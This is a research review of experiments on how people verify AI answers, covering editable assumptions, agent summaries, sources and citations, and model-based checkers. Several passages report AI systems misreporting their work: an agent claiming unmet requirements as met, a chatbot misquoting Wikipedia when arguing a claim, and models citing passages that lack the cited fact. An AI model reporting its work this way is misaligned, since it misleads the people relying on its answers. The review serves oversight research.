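In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) measured how often people try to correct an AI's assumptions. They asked 15 people who regularly analyze data to work with ChatGPT and a plugin that ran its code. Of the participants' 301 prompts, 36 corrected an assumption. In one, a participant explained that a row could belong to several categories, not only to the closest one. The count excludes wrong assumptions that nobody noticed, and there may have been many. The AI's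 responses averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation, and participants often lost track of what it had assumed earlier. Some asked it to ignore its previous steps and start again.

### Assumptions that users can edit

Kazemitabaar and colleagues then built two interfaces that show assumptions as text the user can edit. Phasewise covers the whole task in three stages. It shows the columns the AI considers relevant, with its assumptions about each one, then a plan in plain language, then the code. Stepwise handles one small goal at a time. For each goal, it shows a few assumptions paired with the actions that follow from them, and waits for the user's approval before writing and running the code.

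In an experiment, 18 experienced Python users tried both interfaces and a chatbot, doing two tasks with each. The researchers chose and altered the tasks so that the AI always failed at first. For example, when asked for the five best-rated Nivea products, it overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and misread the ratings column. Participants had 15 minutes per task. If they said they had finished while a mistake remained, the researcher pointed it out and they continued.

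| | Chatbot | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks not completed, out of 36 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Times people called a faulty result finished | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Average minutes per completed task | 9 | 11 | 10 |

Neither completion nor speed improved. The completion figures are weak evidence of how well people checked, though, because the researcher pointed out the mistakes they had missed. A better measure is how often people called a faulty result finished (middle row), which happened in 36% of tasks with the chatbot and 22% with Stepwise. This difference is in the hoped-for direction, but it is only about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be chance. The experiment also could not measure false alarms, because the AI's first answer was never correct.

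Participants felt significantly more in control with both new interfaces, and they found checking easier. The chatbot also listed its assumptions, so these ratings do not show the effect of seeing assumptions. However, the chatbot did not let participants edit the assumptions, and it lacked other features, such as a side panel for questions about the data. One participant said that editing made them more critical of the assumptions, while with the chatbot's fixed list they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical".

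An early edit could erase changes the user had already made further down, so some people avoided going back. Some edits also seemed to have no effect on the model's output, so a user might read the corrected assumption on the screen while the code still followed the old one, as with the shop's $72 average. People also felt more overwhelmed by information with Phasewise than with the chatbot.

### Assumptions made by a web-browsing agent

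An agent that browses the web makes many more choices for the user, some of them only after it has started. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, an agent that shows its plan, a description of every action and screenshots of the pages it visits. All the participants worked at a large technology company and had experience with AI agents.

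In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family of two adults and two small children would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six users noticed, but none of the three reached the correct figure.

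The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. Only two people found this out, one because the agent brought it up and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. Both asked for the resident prices, but the agent failed to supply them. A third hidden choice was the day of the visit, which affected the ticket price. The three people who noticed this choice each wanted a different price (the average, the highest or the weekend price), so no single default would have suited them all.

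The agent's assumption about residency seemed to depend on the layout of the website. On the aquarium's site, visitors have to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent consistently left it unticked. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that the user was a resident. A family comparing the two memberships would have received the non-resident price for the aquarium and the resident price for the museum, with no warning in either answer.

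### Flowchart, citation and specification

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of the agent's work. The flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design was a short written justification with underlined phrases that users could click to see the matching screenshots. The specification listed what a correct answer required, with a check mark beside each requirement the agent had met, and then the assumptions that affected the answer. For a museum membership, one assumption was that the family would not bring guests. The specification left out most of the agent's process.

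Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each design to judge three finished answers, two of which were wrong.

| Design | Judgements right when the answer was wrong | Judgements right when the answer was correct | Seconds per answer | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 | 2.75 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 | 2.17 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 | 2.08 |

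People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because the steps can look sensible even when one was carried out badly. People judged both right and wrong answers better with the specification, but each design was tested with different questions, and the specification's may have been easier. Chance could also explain much of the gap, since each figure for wrong answers comes from only 23 judgements.

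Six participants praised the listed assumptions, and two used them to find errors. The requirements probably helped too. One participant ranked the specification first because it was the only design that showed what the agent had failed to find. Participants also took longest with the specification and went back to the full log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation design. Several found a list of requirements confusing without an explanation of how the agent had reached its answer.

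### The final interface

The third study tested an interface that placed the requirements and assumptions next to the agent's full log and linked each entry to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the old one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Old interface | New interface |
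|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Seconds taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these changes as Hedges' g, which puts seconds, percentages and ratings on one scale by expressing the difference between two averages in standard deviations. For the time people took to catch an error, the difference is −41 seconds and the standard deviation is about 62 seconds, which gives a ratio of −0.67. Small samples tend to exaggerate this ratio, so Hedges' g multiplies it by a correction, here about 0.97, to give −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8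 is large, regardless of sign.

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a small effect (g = 0.18). Both extra correct decisions came from people accepting correct answers. Discrimination therefore rose from 46 to 54 points, but people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface.

The largest effect was on confidence. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface (g = 0.85). With the old one, people who accepted an answer were 1.4 points more confident if it was correct than if it was wrong, so their confidence gave some indication of whether the answer was correct. With the new interface, people who accepted a wrong answer were about as confident as those who accepted a correct one. This could matter more than the 41 seconds, because people who feel unsure may look for a second opinion before they act.

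The check marks may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers wrote the requirements and assumptions by hand, following the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark beside it. One participant explained a decision by saying that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, which can be true even when the answer is wrong.

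### What 12 people can show

A study in which twelve people each try both interfaces can reveal how a design fails and can detect a very large effect, but it is too small to rule out a modest one. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points. The study could have produced this result even if the new interface actually helps people catch many more errors, or leads them to catch many fewer.

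The speed result is uncertain too, because its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12 and so includes zero. The result also covers only the errors that people caught, which may have differed between the interfaces. Of the paper's nine intervals, only the one for confidence after a missed error excludes zero, and it starts at 0.01. If the interface had no effect, there would be about a 37% chance that at least one of nine independent intervals would exclude zero. The calculation of the intervals also treats several ratings from one person as though they came from different people. Both the rise in false confidence and the gain in speed are therefore tentative and need checking in a larger study.

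Stated assumptions may also help more in practice than this study found. The questions came from a benchmark, a standard test set with fixed answers, and participants only imagined that they had asked them. Someone who reads "assumes no guests" alongside a stranger's question has no guests in mind, so they can only judge whether the assumption is plausible. A user who plans to bring a grandmother would immediately see that it is wrong. Half the participants said that the assumptions would be more useful in everyday work than they were in the study.

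### Asking people to find a plan's assumptions

A system can make users look for assumptions instead of listing them itself. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. A cognitive forcing function is a prompt, meant to make people think, that they have to deal with before they can continue. In the online study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article or analyzing customer reviews. The researchers had planted a mistake in three of the five plans, and the corresponding drafts contained the same mistakes.

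One group of 45 people chose at least one step of each plan and said what the AI must have assumed when it proposed that step. They either picked from a few options or answered in their own words. Another group of 50 chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group of 59 did both exercises, and the remaining 60 people only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, which the researchers used to measure overreliance.

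Overreliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the what-if group. The reported effect size implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points between them. No other difference in overreliance was significant, including the one between the assumptions group and the people who only clicked "Proceed". The evidence for assumption questions is therefore clearer when they are compared with what-if questions than with no questions. The assumptions group also rejected sound drafts least often, which suggests that the questions did not merely make people suspicious, but none of the differences in that rate was significant.

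A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the first. It puts the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group at 0.45 times those in the group with no exercise, which would mean the questions made feedback less accurate. But this analysis reverses the raw results' ranking of all four groups. It also finds that people were more accurate on the faulty drafts, while the raw results show they were less accurate. Most likely, the model predicted inaccurate feedback and the paper mistakenly describes it as predicting accurate feedback. If so, the assumption questions cut the odds of inaccurate feedback by more than half compared with no exercise, a much better result than the paper claims. The comparison with no exercise remains unsettled until Ghosh and colleagues clarify this.

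To gauge whether trust shifted, the researchers asked people before and after the exercise how ready the draft was. Those who had looked for assumptions changed their rating more often than those who had done no exercise, but the difference was no longer significant after the same adjustment. A changed rating is also a weak measure of calibration, since people can change their minds in the wrong direction.

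People rated the double exercise as more helpful than either single exercise, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, the exercises prompted some participants to return to plan steps and source documents they had skipped. One was unsure how to begin checking a draft until the assumptions question led them to a step that relied on information the AI had never received. The method could plausibly work by getting people to return to such material, which a list of assumptions may not do because a person can read it without going back to anything.

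### What professional decision-makers asked for

In *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026), five professionals from banking, marketing, consulting, construction and finance, with an average of 14 years of experience, described how they work with chatbots. Three wanted assumptions, uncertainty and alternative options laid out so that they could judge a recommendation and justify it to others. Three complained about how long it took to make a chatbot understand their goal. One, who said that "solving the wrong problem faster is still the wrong problem", wanted the chatbot to ask questions and offer possible answers to choose from.

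They did not want questions about everything. When the researchers showed them early designs that commented on the quality of the reasoning, four of the five preferred a concrete recommendation to a question they would have to think about. The two preferences are compatible because the user may be the only person who knows the goal, while answering a question such as "why does this matter?" is work the user wanted help with.

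Chang and colleagues built these requests into a system, also called Criticality, that divides an AI's reasoning into editable parts such as purpose, assumptions, points of view and consequences. It attaches passages from the user's documents to each claim and marks whether they support or contradict it. Thirteen people each made two decisions based on documents, one with Criticality and one with ChatGPT 5 Pro. Raters who did not know which system had been used gave higher marks to the justifications written with Criticality. Because the study compared whole systems, it does not show how much of the difference came from making assumptions visible. The higher marks also do not show that the decisions were better, since a tool that prompts people to mention assumptions and consequences will probably improve the justification first.

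### Stating an assumption or asking a question

When a request leaves something unspecified, a system can make an assumption and state it, or it can ask the user. None of these studies randomly assigned people to one approach or the other, so the evidence is limited to what users said they wanted and how they behaved with systems that mostly made the assumption for them.

In the first Magentic-UI study, six of the 12 participants liked the agent's clarifying questions and wanted more of them, and two of those six wanted the questions grouped into a single interruption. Eight of the 12 wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, but a question that comes up halfway through can hold up the work until they return. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every choice, such as whether to trust a particular website, would overburden people.

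The costs can be compared with invented numbers. Suppose that answering a question takes one minute and reading a stated assumption takes six seconds, or 0.1 minutes. If the assumption is wrong, a user who notices spends five minutes having the work redone, and a user who does not notice loses 100 minutes. Asking is then worthwhile when the chance that the assumption is wrong exceeds

(1 − 0.1) / (share who notice × 5 + share who miss it × 100)

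If half of users notice a wrong assumption, as with the estimated ticket price, the threshold for asking is 0.9/52.5, or about 1.7%. If a clear list raises that share to 90%, the threshold rises to about 6%, so clearer statements let a system ask fewer questions. When a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, asking makes sense even if the system is fairly sure of the answer.

This calculation depends on users knowing what they want before the work starts, and often they don't. Several Magentic-UI users changed their goals after seeing partial results, for example by adding dishes to an order once they had read the menu. Participants in the data-analysis experiment frequently wanted to see a first result before correcting anything. If asked at the start, these users would have had to state preferences they had not yet formed. An assumption stated beside a first result gives them something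 concrete to react to.

Stepwise falls between the two approaches because it states its assumptions and then waits for the user's approval. Several participants said that the pauses made them check each part and think about unusual cases. Others disliked having to approve one step without knowing what the next would be, and the pauses also delayed visible results. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest letting the AI attempt the whole task first and then giving the user many places to step in. That suits an analysis that is easy to rerun, but not an agent that is about to buy tickets.

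### What lists of assumptions have improved

So far, the clearest benefits are in how people experience the work. They ask to see the assumptions, feel more in control when they can edit them, and may find some mistakes sooner. No experiment has yet shown that people catch more wrong answers because a system lists its assumptions. The closest test found no change in the number caught and a possible rise in misplaced confidence. The most encouraging result on overreliance comes from people who had to work out the assumptions themselves, but the benefit is clear only in comparison with a different exercise.

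The existing experiments have mostly tested stated assumptions where they are least useful, because participants checked answers to questions somebody else had written and so had little private knowledge of what the request meant. A better test would use people's own requests and have the system misread some of them on purpose. Some participants would see the assumption stated, some would get a question and some would get only the answer. Researchers would count how many misreadings each group caught and how often people rejected answers based on a correct reading. The second count matters because people who can edit an assumption may replace a right one with a wrong one, as happened to correct plans in the plan-then-execute study. The results would also depend on how completely the model can list its own assumptions, since people who see a short list may think nothing else was in doubt.

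## Experiments with sources and quoted passages

A reader who has only a model's stated assumptions and reasoning steps can judge only whether they are plausible and fit together. A source lets the reader check a claim against something the model did not write. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. In one question, a woman puts one grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubles the amount on each square after that. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, an error that rechecking the doubling could not reveal. One participant first accepted the answer, then found the mistake by checking ChatGPT's sources.

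Each participant answered three questions. Participants agreed with 33 of ChatGPT's 34 correct first answers and nine of its 13 wrong ones. They then tried the questions again after seeing examples of follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources. Over both rounds, participants who checked the sources behind a wrong answer ended up right in seven cases and kept the wrong answer in four. There were few cases, and participants chose when to check, so an experiment is needed to determine whether the sources made the difference.

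### Passages instead of explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* is the earliest such experiment covered here. Its 80 participants, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims that other people had written to fool readers. Half of the claims were false. The passages were ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system picked, and the explanations included ChatGPT's verdict on the claim. People who read wrong explanations judged the claims less accurately than chance.

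| Shown with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were almost as accurate with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), but they took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and one minute with explanations. With both, they took 2.7 minutes and were no more accurate than with passages alone.

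When people who had only an explanation caught a wrong one, the reason they gave most often was that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). Those who also had the passages said they mostly relied on them (64%). So without a source, people often depended on contradictions in the explanation to catch errors.

The comparison is flawed because only the groups with a standard explanation saw ChatGPT's verdict. People with passages alone may have avoided its mistakes partly because they didn't see the verdict.

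### Full text, passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by showing everyone the AI's answer. Their 162 participants checked tables that an AI had filled in from three news articles about threatened animals. Each table gave the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

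Each group of 54 people could open one kind of evidence: the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, or an explanation by a language model. The rows for acceptance of right answers, acceptance of wrong answers, and discrimination are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
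|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 90.9% | 84.1% | 98.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26.3% | 19.3% | 59.5% |
| Discrimination (points) | 64.5 | 64.8 | 38.6 |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

People given three passages told right answers from wrong ones as well as people given the full article, and took 28% less time. People given explanations were faster still, but they accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people given the full article. The share of correct judgements doesn't reveal this problem, and its differences were not statistically significant. Most answers were right, so people who accepted nearly everything still judged 81% correctly. At these acceptance rates, explanations would lead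 to more correct judgements than the full article if the AI were right more than about 82% of the time, although people would still accept more wrong answers.

Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they prompted that AI to justify the answer. The explanations may therefore have looked more independent than they were. The AI sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those objections. A model asked to check the answers would probably have objected more often, so the result applies mainly to one-sided explanations.

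Passages worked less well for answers that summarized or listed several things, such as the threats to an animal. People with passages accepted fewer of these answers than people with the full article. They may have rejected right answers because three paragraphs did not cover every item. For short answers, such as the location, accuracy was similar in all three groups.

The experiment confirms the earlier finding that people accept more wrong answers with an explanation than with passages, but the passages added less reading time than before. In the fact-checking study, reading ten paragraphs averaging 188 words took two and a half times as long as reading an explanation. Here, reading three paragraphs took only 1.3 times as long. The tasks were different, but showing less text probably accounts for much of the reduction.

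### Links beside a chatbot's answer

Most chatbots give links rather than passages, so the reader has to open the page and find the relevant part. In their second study, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, along with responses from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both an explanation and links. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

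| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

Discrimination starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones. Links alone raised discrimination by 16 points, about three times the standard error. They made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Few displays in earlier experiments did both. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, and their six-point gain in discrimination could be due to chance.

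Adding links to an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers by about six points, and adding passages in the fact-checking study reduced it by eight. Neither drop is conclusive by itself, but both suggest that a source undoes only part of the harm of a wrong explanation. At the rates in the table, removing the explanation and keeping only the links would lead people to give fewer correct answers if the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time.

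Some explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained such a contradiction, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

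### Citations that nobody opens

A link can influence people who never open it. In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants opened no links, and people opened at least one in only 26% of the cases where they could. In the think-aloud study, where a researcher was watching, they did so in 64% of cases, so neither number reliably shows how often people open links in ordinary use.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who left the links closed and about 20% when there were no links. People who open links may be more careful anyway. They still agreed with 63% of the wrong answers, close to the 66% of wrong verdicts that people accepted in the claim-checking experiment by He and colleagues, where the passages were already on the screen.

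People accepted no more of Theta's wrong answers when they left links unopened than when there were no links, but the links may still have reassured them. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, average confidence in the final answer was 5.43 out of 7 with links and 4.92 without. Participants also wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

People can be satisfied with AI answers without checking the references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. The rates of clicking on references and hovering over them stayed below 25% for every system, yet the students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Every system gave references, so the study can't show whether the references caused the satisfaction.

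In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answers came with different signs of the chatbot's confidence or sources, or with none. These signs had small effects on people's first impressions of the chatbot, and the effects vanished once people learned whether the answer was correct. Outside an experiment, though, people often act on an answer before learning it was wrong.

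Irons and colleagues replaced participants who repeatedly failed to open the evidence. Their results therefore show how well passages work for people who read them. The benefit is likely to be smaller in a system where users must click a button to see the passages.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

If people trust a citation without reading it, an irrelevant one should reassure them too. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were web addresses taken at random from other people's questions.

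Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and random ones raised it by 0.13. The smaller increase could easily be chance, although Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust. Their analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found stronger evidence of misplaced trust. They showed answers from Google's AI search, on topics such as vaccines and inflation, to 4,927 Americans. Adding reference links raised trust and willingness to share the answer, and broken, invalid or made-up links did so about as much as valid ones. The two studies' results may differ because a web address about an unrelated subject looks wrong at a glance, while a reader may have to open an invented link to discover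 the problem. Both studies measured trust, so neither shows how many false claims people would accept because of a bad citation.

A model can also misreport a real source. In the fact-checking study, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history for wins. ChatGPT wrote that Wikipedia ranked Torre third when asked to argue for the claim, but gave the correct rank, fifth, when asked to argue against it. Some participants believed the wrong version, and they did not have the Wikipedia passages to check it.

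In that study, people who accepted wrong explanations often said that quotations from the passages had convinced them, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. A quotation gives readers a reason to believe the model, but it supports the claim only if it is accurate and relevant, and readers need the surrounding passage to check that.

### Passages chosen to fit the answer

A system that searches for text resembling its own answer may find only text that agrees with it. Both newer experiments ran this risk. Irons and colleagues used each answer, right or wrong, as the search query for its passages. Kim and colleagues got links for Theta's wrong answers by asking the search engine Perplexity why each one was correct and using the pages it cited.

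The evidence still helped people, probably because little of it supported the wrong answers. For example, an article about a Scottish bird study contains no paragraph that places the study in Alberta. But suppose a report gives a preliminary figure of 40% and corrects it to 25% ten pages later. If the AI answers 40%, a search based on that answer will return the preliminary figure, and a careful reader who sees only that passage will approve the mistake. None of these experiments tested this kind of error, which is likely to be common when a model misreads a document rather than inventing something.

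Models can also cite a passage for a fact they learned in training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested for this by removing the fact from the passages. In 35 cases, a model still stated the fact from memory and cited a passage, so the cited passage never contained it. When a model had drawn its claim from the passages, the one it cited contained the fact 96.5% of the time. The models had picked citations that seemed to agree with what they had written.

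Readers would notice that the specific fact was missing if they looked for it, but they might not if they only skimmed for general agreement. An automatic checker did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claim apart, and on average it rated the remembered claims as better supported. The tests used small models, so they do not show how often the best current systems do this.

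## Tests in which a model does the checking

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model to judge answers instead. In some studies the model stands in for a human reader, to show how well a justification exposes mistakes. In others the model is a checker whose verdict a user would see. The same model may not suit both jobs, because a stand-in should make the same mistakes as people, while a checker is most useful when it catches mistakes that people miss.

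### A balanced score for justifications

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of verifiability that requires two judgements of every answer. The first rater sees only the question and the answer, and the second also sees the justification. The answers fall into four groups, according to whether they are right or wrong and whether the first rater accepted or rejected them. The score is the average of the second rater's accuracy in each group, with every group counting equally regardless of its size.

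Suppose that 80 of a model's 100 answers are right, and that the same rater judges them all with and without justifications.

| Answer, and judgement without the justification | Answers | Judged correctly with the justification | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 70 | 63 | 90% |
| Right, rejected | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Wrong, rejected | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Wrong, accepted | 8 | 2 | 25% |

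The score is (90 + 60 + 75 + 25)/4 = 62.5%. With the justifications, the rater judged 80 of the 100 answers correctly. A rater who accepted everything would also judge 80 correctly but would score (100 + 100 + 0 + 0)/4 = 50%, the same as guessing.

The score can be above 50% even when the justifications did not help. This rater judged 82 answers correctly without them (70 + 12) and 80 with them. Two of the groups consist entirely of the rater's earlier mistakes, so a rater who looks again will almost always correct some of them, which raises the score. The score is more useful for comparing different justifications judged by the same rater.

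Small groups also make the score noisy. Changing one judgement among the eight wrong answers that the rater first accepted moves the score by about 3 points. Changing one among the 70 easiest right answers moves it by less than 0.4 points.

### How well models stand in for students

Zhu and colleagues used three small models as raters and compared them with 19 undergraduates on competition mathematics problems. Each student judged 16 answers, eight of them with justifications. The students were correct 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. Each figure comes from about 150 judgements, so the difference is smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance. The students had passed an entry test in which they judged AI solutions to similar problems, so they probably needed justifications less than most readers would.

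The researchers measured agreement between models and students with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With justifications, kappa was 0.50. Without them, it was 0.07 when the models replied at once and 0.48 when they could reason briefly first. The researchers therefore allowed this reasoning when they calculated the score.

The paper describes the agreement as high, but 0.50 is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. It also doesn't report how often the students agreed with each other, which would show how much better a model could do. The models are good enough to look for large differences between justifications, but looking for small ones would require a test with people.

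### Do better models write less verifiable justifications?

More accurate models tended to get lower scores. On school arithmetic, three small models that answered 75% to 88% of questions correctly scored between 0.76 and 0.80. Four others answered 93% to 98% correctly but scored between 0.57 and 0.65. Nearly all of the gap arose because raters caught wrong answers less often when a more accurate model had written the justification.

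Zhu and colleagues report the same trend on all five of their question sets, but there are exceptions. Llama 4 Maverick answered 90% of the competition problems correctly and scored highest of the seven models on that set (0.833). An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored highest on questions about common misconceptions, although it was more accurate on them than any of the three small models.

The most accurate models also made very few mistakes for raters to judge. Each set had 200 questions, so a model with 98% accuracy got about four wrong, and half of its score depends on those few. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. Strong models also tend to fail on harder questions, where raters may struggle regardless of the justification. A fairer test would ask every model to justify the same wrong answers.

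The researchers also scored two model families at successive stages of training, on four question sets. Their tables show that the verifiability score rose from the raw model to the finished one in all eight cases, by 0.05 to 0.13, although they conclude that training changed verifiability little. The score rose because right answers became easier to confirm. For one model's arithmetic, raters' accuracy rose from 63% to 90% on right answers that they had first rejected, but fell from 70% to 66% on wrong answers that they had first accepted. Accuracy on these wrong answers was lowest, at 60%, just after the stage that trains a model towards responses people prefer. This fits the fluency account, since people may prefer prose that also makes mistakes harder to spot.

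Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern in 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models. They gave small models the opening part of a trace and asked them to finish the problem. Traces from more accurate models tended to help less (correlation −0.39). However, the published rankings of the 12 models by average accuracy and average helpfulness have a correlation of only about −0.17, which is too weak to rule out chance with so few models. The test used only traces that reached the right answer, so it measures how much a trace helps a model solve a problem rather than check an answer, although the researchers found some evidence that this helpfulness predicts how well weak models can check mathematics and logic.

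### Adding outside information

Zhu and colleagues found two ways to raise the score by rewriting a justification, both of which add information from outside the justification. In "reflect-and-rephrase", a model compares the answer with several other answers to the same question, then rewrites the justification to point out where the answers disagree. This raised the score on mathematics by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models tested. It did not reliably raise the score on factual questions, perhaps because several answers can contain the same false claim.

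For factual questions, "oracle-rephrase" uses a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check each claim in the justification. The rewritten version has a note beside each claim that the stronger model judged wrong or could not verify. Scores rose by 0.03 to 0.09. The notes give readers a second opinion but not a way to check the claims themselves, so their value depends on how reliable the stronger model is.

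Changing the style of the justification did not reliably help. Rewriting it as numbered steps lowered the score on school arithmetic for all three models. But people found more errors when Zhou and colleagues separated the steps and kept the problem's numbers in view. This is probably because a good layout saves people effort, while a model can read a dense paragraph as easily as a list. If so, model raters are a poor way to test displays meant for people.

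Hedged wording also helped little. Hedging every justification worked about as well as hedging only those in which the model had least confidence, because the model's confidence poorly predicted its mistakes.

### How a model scores steps

A process reward model is usually a language model with extra training to judge the steps of a solution. In the method in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), developers insert a marker after every step. The step's score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes" at that marker, where "Yes" means that the step is correct.

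Early checking models learned from human labels. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared rewarding correct steps with rewarding correct final answers on school arithmetic problems. The two methods produced about the same number of correct answers, but more of those answers came from faulty reasoning when only the final answer was rewarded. Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 labels for individual steps in solutions to competition math problems. A model trained on these labels was better at identifying correct solutions than one trained only on final answers.

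Human labels are expensive, so developers often generate labels automatically. For example, they have a model finish a solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, argue that process reward models trained this way measure whether a step could lead to a right answer, not whether the step is correct. A false step can get a good label if the model usually recovers from it. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a process reward model trained on automatic labels was very poor at locating errors.

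Developers also have to decide how to judge a whole solution from its step scores. Suppose four steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.90. The lowest score is 0.40 and the product is about 0.31, so either would signal a problem. The average is 0.79, which hides the weak step. However, multiplying penalizes long solutions. For example, twenty steps that each score 0.97 have a product of only 0.54.

Software can locate an error by picking the first step that scores below a cutoff such as 0.5, which is the third step in this example. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* also estimates the standard deviation of each score and subtracts half of it from the score. A step with a score of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.2 drops to 0.45, which is below a cutoff of 0.5. Lowering the scores this way should catch more errors but also cause more false alarms.

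Step scores can also help a system choose among several attempts at a task. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested this with agents that use software tools. For weaker agents, choosing the attempt with the most good steps, or the highest proportion of good steps, often worked better than judging only the outcome. Selection improved for every agent when the checker first kept the attempts that seemed to succeed, then used the step scores to choose among them.

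### Accuracy on hard solutions

ProcessBench, a standard test of step checkers, is a set of solutions to mathematics problems from school to olympiad level. The checker has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026), which is low if either accuracy is low. For example, a checker with 90% accuracy on correct solutions and 10% on faulty ones scores 18%, although the ordinary average is 50%.

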